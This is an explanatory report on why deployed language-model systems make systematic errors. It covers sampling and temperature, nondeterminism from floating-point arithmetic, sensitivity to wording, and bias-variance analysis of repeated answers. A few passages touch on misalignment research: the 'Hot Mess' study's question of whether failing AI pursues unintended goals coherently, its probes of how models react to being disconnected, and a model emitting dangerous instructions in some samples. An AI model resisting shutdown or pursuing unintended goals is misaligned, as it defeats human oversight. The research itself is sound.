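# Why deployed generative AI systems make systematic errors: randomness, grounding and distribution shift

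## What counts as a systematic error, and what would count as its cause?

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT. The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that computes which pieces of text are likely to follow the text it has received. People ask these systems about medicine, law, travel and much else, and some of the answers are bad. The systems invent facts, answer the same request differently at different times, treat groups of people unequally, and give advice that doesn't suit the person asking.

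One common explanation for systematic errors is that the systems generate text partly by chance. Another is weak grounding, a weak tie between a model's words and either the world or the documents and data in its input. A third is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Two rival explanations are the rewards that developers use in training and faults in the ordinary software around the model. Different errors may well have different explanations. To tell which explanation fits an error, we need to know something about how the system produces an answer and agree on what would count as finding the cause.

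### From training to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is fixed, usually at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model scores every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress that each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next computation. One different token near the start can therefore change everything after it.

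The scores come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its output follows the statistics of a very large body of text. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour with examples of good answers and with rewards. The reward part, called reinforcement learning, pushes the model towards outputs that get higher ratings from people, another model or an automatic check. After that the internal numbers normally stay fixed, so the model's knowledge of the world stops at some date.

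A user's question is only part of what reaches the model. The company that runs the service puts a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user usually can't see. Other software adds the earlier conversation, documents from a search, and results from tools such as databases. This software also checks the model's output and, in some systems, acts on it by issuing a refund or sending an email. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if the search returns a different document when the user types the same words again, the model is answering a different input. The user sees none of this, so an error from any part of the system looks like an error by "the AI".

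Chance enters when the software picks a token. Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting, the temperature, controls how varied the choices are. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles every score, and the probabilities become about 87%, 12% and 2% (rounding accounts for the extra point). The formula has no value at temperature zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest score.

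Whether a lower temperature helps depends on how likely the right token is compared with the others. If the most likely token leads to the right answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces wrong draws from 33% to 13%. If the second most likely token is the right answer, the same change reduces right draws from 24% to 12%, and at a temperature of zero the system is wrong every time.

### Wrong at a steady rate

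A systematic error is an error that recurs at a predictable rate on a kind of request, even if the wrong answer differs each time. This definition is broader than the one used in measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls an error systematic if, over repeated measurements, it "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", as when a scale always reads two kilos heavy. It classes error that varies unpredictably from one reading to the next as random.

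Separating random from systematic errors makes sense for weights, because random errors tend to cancel when one averages many readings. Most answers to questions can't be averaged in this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if the date was known. The replies were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, and averaging such replies would not produce it. Anyone who relies on the system for birthdays has a recurring problem, even though the wrong date changes each time.

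Other errors repeat exactly. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, take a model's wrong answer at temperature zero, draw 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5, and speak of a self-consistent error only if all of them mean the same thing. Asking again will expose the scattered birthdays. It can't expose a self-consistent error, and may even make it look more trustworthy. (Statisticians separate the repeated part of an error from the scattered part under the names statistical bias and variance.)

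A random process can err at a predictable rate. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and define the error rate as the total probability that the model puts on the errors. This rate can be large even if each error is unlikely. For each person, one birthday is true and 364 are false, and small probabilities on many false dates can add up. If only the top token in the toy vocabulary is right, each draw at temperature 1 has about a 33% chance of being wrong. Nobody can predict which users will get a wrong answer, but if a thousand ask, about 335 will get one, and the count will rarely fall outside 305 to 365.

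The prediction holds only while the model, the settings and the mix of questions stay the same. Editing the system prompt, for example, may change the error rate.

### Causes that overlap

In this report, a root cause is a condition that, if changed while everything else stayed fixed, would remove or clearly reduce the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of similar theories, which treat causes as means of changing their effects, and warns that they face many philosophical difficulties. Epidemiologists have still found the idea useful. *Educational note*, a short history of their definitions of cause, goes back to Abraham Lilienfeld, who proposed in 1957 to call a factor a cause of a disease if less exposure to it means less of the disease.

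Such a definition lets one error have several root causes at once. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with a light switch. People say the switch turns on the light because it is the last thing anyone moves, but the light also won't come on without power, sound wiring and a working bulb.

Shares of blame can then add up to more than 100%. In a made-up example from Rothman and Greenland, people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 without the smoking and 4 without the drinking, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%). These shares total 142% because some cases need both smoking and drinking, and removing either would have prevented them. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that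 shares worked out one factor at a time usually exceed 100% in total. So even if better documents would remove 70% of a chatbot's errors, other causes could still account for more than 30%.

The apparent cause also depends on what happens to vary. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait in chickens, yellow shanks, that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will conclude that the trait is genetic. Another, who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed, will conclude that it is dietary. Similarly, a company that runs one model on many collections of documents will probably find that errors vary with the documents, while a researcher who compares ten models on one collection will probably find that they vary with the model.

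Some methods force the shares of blame to add up. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) studies agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. If a failure happens only when two steps both go wrong, changing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible, and the shares sum to about two. Shah therefore also computes a Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a simulation with a known answer, this gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an uninvolved third step about zero. Levine, following the statistician Kempthorne, regards any such partition as meaningless when several forces act together. Levine's view is the better one for someone choosing a repair, because fixing either step would have prevented the entire failure, and a score of 0.45 hides that.

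### One wrong visa rule

In an invented case, an airline's travel assistant, built on a language model, wrongly tells a customer that a ten-day trip doesn't require a visa. Real travellers have had similar trouble. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) records how Mark Pollard missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him that he needed no visa for Chile. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported on a Spanish couple who missed a flight to Puerto Rico because ChatGPT hadn't mentioned the online travel authorisation they needed. Both reports describe an error, but neither is enough to establish its cause.

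In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) think it unhelpful to group different kinds of error under the word hallucination, which means a plausible but false statement produced by a model. The word covers arbitrary answers that change with the random draw, errors learned from bad data, falsehoods in pursuit of a reward, and failures of reasoning or generalisation.

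The airline's wrong answer could have come about in at least five ways. The model may have put most of its probability on the right answer but sampled a wrong one. The assistant may have answered from what the model absorbed in training, without consulting any source. The answer may once have been correct, but the government changed the rule after the developers collected their training text. Post-training may have rewarded a confident "no visa needed" over abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by sending the customer to the consulate. Or the software may have found the right official page, but a bug cut it off above the paragraph about the customer's passport.

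Reading the logs may not be enough to choose among these. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Their example comes from ActBench, a collection of safety tests for agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the classified test tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that those services are a weak point. After adjustment the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no effect. Language models also judge transcripts poorly, and Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% at naming the step where a failure began.

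The alternative is to change one thing and run the system again. In *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a step counts as the root cause of a hallucination only if correcting it and rerunning the system turns the wrong final answer into the right one. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a step counts as responsible if at least one of several replacements for it corrects the final answer. If the system samples its output, one such success is weak evidence, because a rerun can produce the right answer by chance. In the toy vocabulary, two thirds of reruns would correct a wrong answer with nothing changed. Shah addresses this by resampling a step many times from the unchanged model and comparing the distributions of outcomes.

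For the travel assistant, the airline should first ask the unchanged system the customer's question, say, 200 times and count the wrong answers. Then it should make one of the changes below and repeat the test.

| Suspected cause | The one thing to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Set the temperature to zero | The error all but disappears |
| No source consulted | Put the current official page into the model's input | The error rate drops |
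| Rule changed since training | Use the same model with training text from after the change, still without the page | The error rate drops |
| Reward for sounding helpful | Use a version whose post-training gave credit for abstention | Referrals to the consulate replace wrong answers |
| Document cut off | Repair the bug so that the whole page gets through | The error rate drops |

If the system starts out wrong 30% of the time, a difference of less than about nine percentage points between two batches of 200 could easily be luck.

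More than one test may succeed. If the rule changed after training and the assistant consulted no source, either newer training text or the official page would fix the error, so both conditions are root causes. The airline could also test whether the rule change matters by asking the assistant about visa rules that have stayed the same since training. This is weaker evidence than changing the model, because it compares different questions.

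Keeping everything else fixed is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a test environment from exact copies of 24 saved states and ran a fixed program from each. When tools were set to fail at random 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. At a 20% failure rate, it differed in 20. The copies had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Several copies of the same state had matched one another throughout, so comparing copies only with each other would have missed the fault.

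Which tests someone can run also depends on their access to the system. The customer can do little more than ask again. The airline can change its documents, its system prompt and its own software, but only the model's developer can change the training. The airline may not even be able to test for an unlucky draw, because Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

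## Why can the same request get different answers?

If the airline asked its assistant the customer's visa question 200 times, it would almost certainly get differently worded answers, and perhaps different visa rules. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which varies with how many other people are using the service. Answers also vary when customers word the question differently or when the provider changes the model without telling anyone.

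### Sampling, and who controls it

The deliberate source of variation is sampling, which uses a pseudo-random number generator. This is an algorithm whose entire output is determined by a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a simulation, in that anyone who fixes the seed, model, input, settings and details of the arithmetic will get the same answer again.

Few customers of commercial AI services can hold all of those fixed. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and says "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft warns developers that answers still vary fairly often even when the seed and the reported server configuration both match, and that longer answers vary more. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed setting. According to a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company has deprecated the seed in one of its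 interfaces and left it out of another.

Developers are also losing control over temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers to omit the setting when they call Claude Fable 5.2, and some values return an error. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature for that earlier model. The forwarding service OpenRouter accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, but its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the setting has no effect. A developer who sets it to zero there and still gets varying answers could easily misidentify the cause.

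Much of the research on temperature zero therefore uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The same input often produces different text at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the most likely token. The differences start with how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an example with three digits: 1230 plus 23.4 makes 1253.4, but the computer can keep only 1250. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions:

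(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that it has no digits left to record the difference, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In another demonstration, the company added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

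A language model's scores come from an enormous number of such additions. If the computer always did them in the same order, it would make the same rounding errors and produce the same scores each time. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models have many cores working in parallel. The routines that generate text mostly add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which core finishes first, although a popular theory holds that this is why answers vary. Thinking Machines Lab tested the theory by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit.

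The order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. GPU routines called kernels divide the work among the cores. When the batch is large, each core can do all the adding for its share of the requests. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a sum among several cores and combines the subtotals. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. In one test with large numbers, a row of a matrix product changed by as much as 1,669 depending on whether the GPU computed it alone or together with 2,047 other rows.

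Standard kernels are not batch-invariant, so their result for one request can depend on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers twice, but each user controls only one request in the set and so sees answers change for no visible reason.

Most of these rounding differences are too small to change the choice of token, but they can change it when two tokens nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the answers diverged from there.

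The company then measured how often this happens. It asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

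Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true. The experiment counted distinct texts, not errors, and some of the 80 texts may make the same claims in different words.

The fix slows the model down. On one GPU with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the company improved one kernel. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that software for running models has since begun to adopt such kernels. Other methods now cause less slowdown. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard kernels but holds the batch size and the layout of the protected request constant, whatever the other requests contain. In the paper's tests, this increased waiting time by 0.5–0.8% compared with ordinary batching.

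They also found an exception to the company's account. On one type of GPU, a widely used attention routine produced different text for the same prompt even when the model was handling a single request. Switching the routine off solved the problem. Batch size is probably the main cause on most servers, but not the only one.

When a system can take actions, the main concern is how often a change in its text changes what it does. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that called for using a software tool, and two of the resulting calls, about 1%, changed when the batch changed. That rate is tolerable in a chat but less so when the call issues a refund.

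### How far rounding can move a test score

The number format also matters. Many services run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

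| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The largest deviation, 9 points, amounts to fewer than three questions, because the test has only 30 questions worth 3.3 points each. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. The text of its answers varied much more. In BF16, over 90% of its MATH500 answers diverged at some point when the configuration changed, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models are probably more affected because their answers are long and contain many near ties.

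FP32 uses twice as much memory as BF16 and takes twice as long to run. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. They didn't test models with more than 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the spread may differ in the largest commercial systems.

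Rounding also affects services that sample. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities in four models changed as they varied the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. The results were similar across all four models. At temperatures above zero, the server's load therefore slightly changes the probabilities from which the software samples.

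Differences between machine configurations seem to add variance to a model's answers without pushing them in any one direction. When Yuan and colleagues switched to sampling and averaged 64 runs per configuration, the standard deviation of average AIME accuracy across configurations was less than one percentage point for every model. If some machines reliably made a model worse, averaging wouldn't have shrunk the differences this much.

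### The wording of the request

Nobody at the airline would call a reworded question a source of randomness, but it often changes the answer more than the dice do.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase questions from four tests of facts and mathematics. They removed paraphrases that changed the meaning and gave the rest to 13 models at temperature zero. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the verdict (right or wrong) on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings. These differences largely cancel out in the average because some questions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

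Those differences could have come from rounding, so the same group later compared rewording a question with repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave four models about 400 questions in seven wordings each and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. In the twelfth, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a difference. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. At temperature zero, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, and different wordings in up to 16.4%.

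Systems that look up documents before answering seem to show a similar pattern. In the tests reported in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), differences between three repeated runs were small compared with the accuracy lost when people rewrote the query in their own words.

These small instabilities add up across users. If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of its possible wordings, five customers who each phrase it differently will all get the right answer only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The chance that at least one of them gets it is 99.97%. The October study used both measures to compare 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores. In about half the pairs, the model that was better at getting at least one of five answers right was worse at getting all five right. An airline should care about getting all five right, since each customer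 relies on the answer they receive.

Most of the models in these two studies are small or fairly old, and the newest that the later study discusses is GPT-5.4 mini. Evidence on newer models is patchier and mixed. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original a model's inventions are, asks for a creature from an alien planet. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings with substitutions like "picture" for "imagine". Each new wording got only ten responses, so some of that range may be due to chance. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested the two models on questions about H5N1 bird flu, with five different instructions on how to reason. The choice of instruction affected how consistent the answers were, but the instruction that produced the least consistent answers differed between the two models.

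By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about decisions in which protecting someone or something conflicts with the consequences, and four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their overall behaviour. This is a counterexample, but it concerns averages, and the July study found that individual answers can flip while averages barely change.

Older studies found larger effects. Faghih and colleagues cite a finding that trivial formatting changes could shift accuracy by as much as 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. The effect has probably shrunk since then, but the tests differ too much to say by how much.

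### When the model changes underneath

The same request can also reach a different model. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers may put a new version behind an old name without saying so. Smaller changes can matter too. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and it supplies a code, the system fingerprint, so that developers can detect these updates.

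Some documented changes are invisible to the person typing the question, who sees only one assistant. When a request doesn't specify an effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. Anthropic warns that the request still succeeds and that the change shows up only in cost, speed and results. Developers can also have an older model answer requests that Fable 5.2 declines.

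An upgrade can raise a model's average score and still make some answers less dependable. Faghih and colleagues examined 119 changes, such as moving to a larger model or switching on reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, moving up one model size made answers more dependable across wordings for 24% of the questions and less dependable for 5%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, switching on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models lowered accuracy by only 3 points on average, but answers became more dependable for 25% of the questions and less dependable for 32%. A company unaware that its provider had made such a change would see only that some customers had started getting different answers.

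### Should a model always give the same answer?

Thinking Machines Lab treats variation at temperature zero as a bug and rejects the attitude that a little more noise is acceptable in systems that are "already 'probabilistic'". One reason is that engineers can't easily debug a fault they can't reproduce. The other concerns reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another computes the training updates. Because the two programs round differently, the model being trained isn't quite the one that produced the answers. In the company's experiment, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch. It ran smoothly when the programs' results matched bit for bit, and also when they differed but a standard statistical correction was applied.

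*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues for reproducibility on governance grounds. Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs. Hatta is mainly concerned with rebuilding a whole model from its data and code, which is much harder than repeating one answer, but the same reasoning applies to a customer's complaint. If the airline can't reproduce the answer the customer received, it can't show what went wrong.

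Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view in a paper whose subtitle includes the words "Deterministic Inference Kills". They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and that a single fixed answer hides that range. Their strongest example is safety testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its sampled answers to some prompt. A test at temperature zero will probably show a harmless answer every time, but 200 sampled answers would have about an 87% chance of including at least one dangerous one. They also point to methods that improve reasoning by sampling several solutions and comparing them, which can't work if every solution is the same.

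They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical to the last bit. Distributional reproducibility means the mix of answers stays the same from one set of runs to the next, and semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They would prioritise the last two over bitwise determinism, which seems right for most users. A traveller, for example, doesn't care whether the assistant writes "you need a visa" or "a visa is required".

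But much of the disagreement disappears once sampling and rounding are treated separately. Batch-invariant kernels remove the rounding differences and still allow sampling. A tester can draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 seeds to see the range, then replay any one of them exactly. Qi and colleagues describe a way to do this by tying the random numbers to the request instead of to its place in the batch. Joshi and colleagues make a good case against judging a model by one answer at temperature zero, but that case gives little reason to reject reproducible arithmetic. They themselves call bitwise determinism "extremely valuable" for debugging and some audits.

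Exact repeatability also has limits. Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only on the same type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with pairs of implementations that are each perfectly repeatable but produce different results. If two such implementations give different visa rules in response to the same question, at least one is wrong, even if each gives the same answer every time.

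### A repeatable error is still an error

In the FP32 column of the table above, a spread of zero means that the model got the same number of questions wrong on every machine. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a case closer to practical use, in which researchers gave models a fixed set of genetic data and asked for the 20 most important genes. Some models returned highly stable lists when the same prompt was repeated, but a slightly different prompt could produce a list with almost no genes in common. The two prompts differed a little in emphasis, so some change was reasonable. Still, anyone who had only repeated the first prompt would have taken the stability as a sign that the answer was well founded.

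Determinism would make the airline's wrong visa answer easier to investigate. Its engineers could replay the customer's exact request, repair the cut-off document, and know that any change in the answer came from the repair. Determinism would also make the 200-run test useless in its original form, because every run would give the same answer and the measured error rate would be either 0% or 100%. The airline would have to ask the question in 200 different wordings instead, which is closer to what its customers do.

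## Are the errors scattered or always the same?

Suppose the airline's assistant gives the wrong visa rule 30% of the time. Every customer might face the same 30% risk, or the assistant might always fail the three customers in ten who word the question a certain way. If everyone faces the same risk, the software can ask the model 11 times and pass on the majority answer, which cuts the error rate to about 8%. If certain wordings always fail, those customers will get the wrong rule however often the software asks.

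### Two parts of an error

Suppose the true baggage allowance is 20 kilos and an assistant, asked three times, answers 22, 24 and 26. The average answer is 24, so the statistical bias, the error that remains after averaging, is 4 kilos. The variance is the mean squared distance of the answers from their own average, (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.7. The total error is the mean squared distance from the truth, (4 + 16 + 36) / 3 = 18.7, which equals the square of the statistical bias, 16, plus the variance.

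Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this split to language models:

error = (statistical bias)² + variance

Statisticians traditionally use the bias-variance decomposition to compare many models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one finished model the same question many times. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when every error repeats, to 1, when the errors are all scatter. For the baggage answers, it is 0.14.

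The split also works for answers that are either right or wrong. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and p is the chance of a right answer. The error is then 1 − p, the squared statistical bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The table applies this to two models answering a question with two options. The last column gives the chance that the majority of 11 independent answers is right.

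| Chance that one answer is right | Error | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Share due to variance | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% | 25% |

### When voting helps and when it hurts

The two models in the table have the same variance, but voting makes one more accurate and the other less accurate. With 101 answers instead of 11, the majority is right about 98% of the time for the better model and 2% for the worse one. Voting removes the scatter around a model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, the model is wrong more consistently.

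When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can produce the right one even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered across many different answers, so the right answer still gets the most votes. In the book's example from school mathematics, voting among 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

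Voting works less well on harder questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. Stronger models get more of these questions right, so voting probably harms their accuracy on fewer of them.

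A mix of easy and hard questions also makes it difficult to choose how many answers to draw. Suppose a model takes a test of two-option questions, with an 85% chance of getting each question right in one half and a 45% chance in the other. Drawing one answer per question gives an average score of 65%. Taking the majority of 11 answers gives 68%, but the majority of 101 gives only 58%, because the majority is by then wrong on most of the harder questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research that found accuracy changing direction as the number of answers grew and attributed this to a mix of easy and hard questions.

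Even a large majority among a model's answers is an unreliable sign that the majority answer is right. In Bahuguna's tests, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, even on the questions where its answers agreed most. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4.1, which was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure comes from runs submitted by students, who didn't record the exact model version.

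Althoubi's experiment suggests that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often. It ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which leaves what each model learned in training unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons limited to questions the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it isn't just because the questions still missed with reasoning are harder.

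Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of a model's answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, and this roughly offset the greater agreement among wrong answers. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

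### Do harder tasks bring more scatter?

Hägele and colleagues ask whether a very capable AI system that goes wrong will consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, or behave erratically and cause something more like an industrial accident. They treat errors dominated by statistical bias as a sign of a consistent wrong goal, and errors dominated by variance as a sign of erratic behaviour.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The tests were GPQA, MMLU, the software repairs in SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The worked examples in the prompt also varied on GPQA and MMLU, so some of the variance in those results comes from context as well as sampling.

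In every setting, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with above-median reasoning length for that question were more scattered than the shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the scatter, except on Sonnet 4.

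As Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy MMLU questions but a larger share on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. In a separate test, they averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, a method called ensembling. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the statistical bias stayed the same.

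*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the blogger RobertM, criticises how the paper measures incoherence. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a statistical bias of 0.000001. The measure rates this model as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it makes hardly any errors. RobertM also objects that a small model may keep making the same mistake because it lacks the ability to do better, so the repetition isn't evidence about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a model like the imagined one would be less worrying because its bad behaviour wouldn't be consistent from one run to the next. The paper's authors conceded in the comments on the post that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

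A more serious problem with the finding on model size is that the score tends to rise as models improve, even if their answers change less often. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the paper's code on invented answers to a question with three options. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1.0, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. This happens because the multiple-choice version of the measure uses a kind of average that puts almost all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the statistical bias almost vanishes and every remaining error is counted as variance. The simpler arithmetic in the table above has a similar property, since the share due to variance there equals the chance of a right answer.

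Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of scatter to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question differ. In all three model families, the largest model showed less scatter than the smallest on every measure, even on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. I think these results better describe what happens as models grow, and they leave little support for the claim that larger models fail more erratically.

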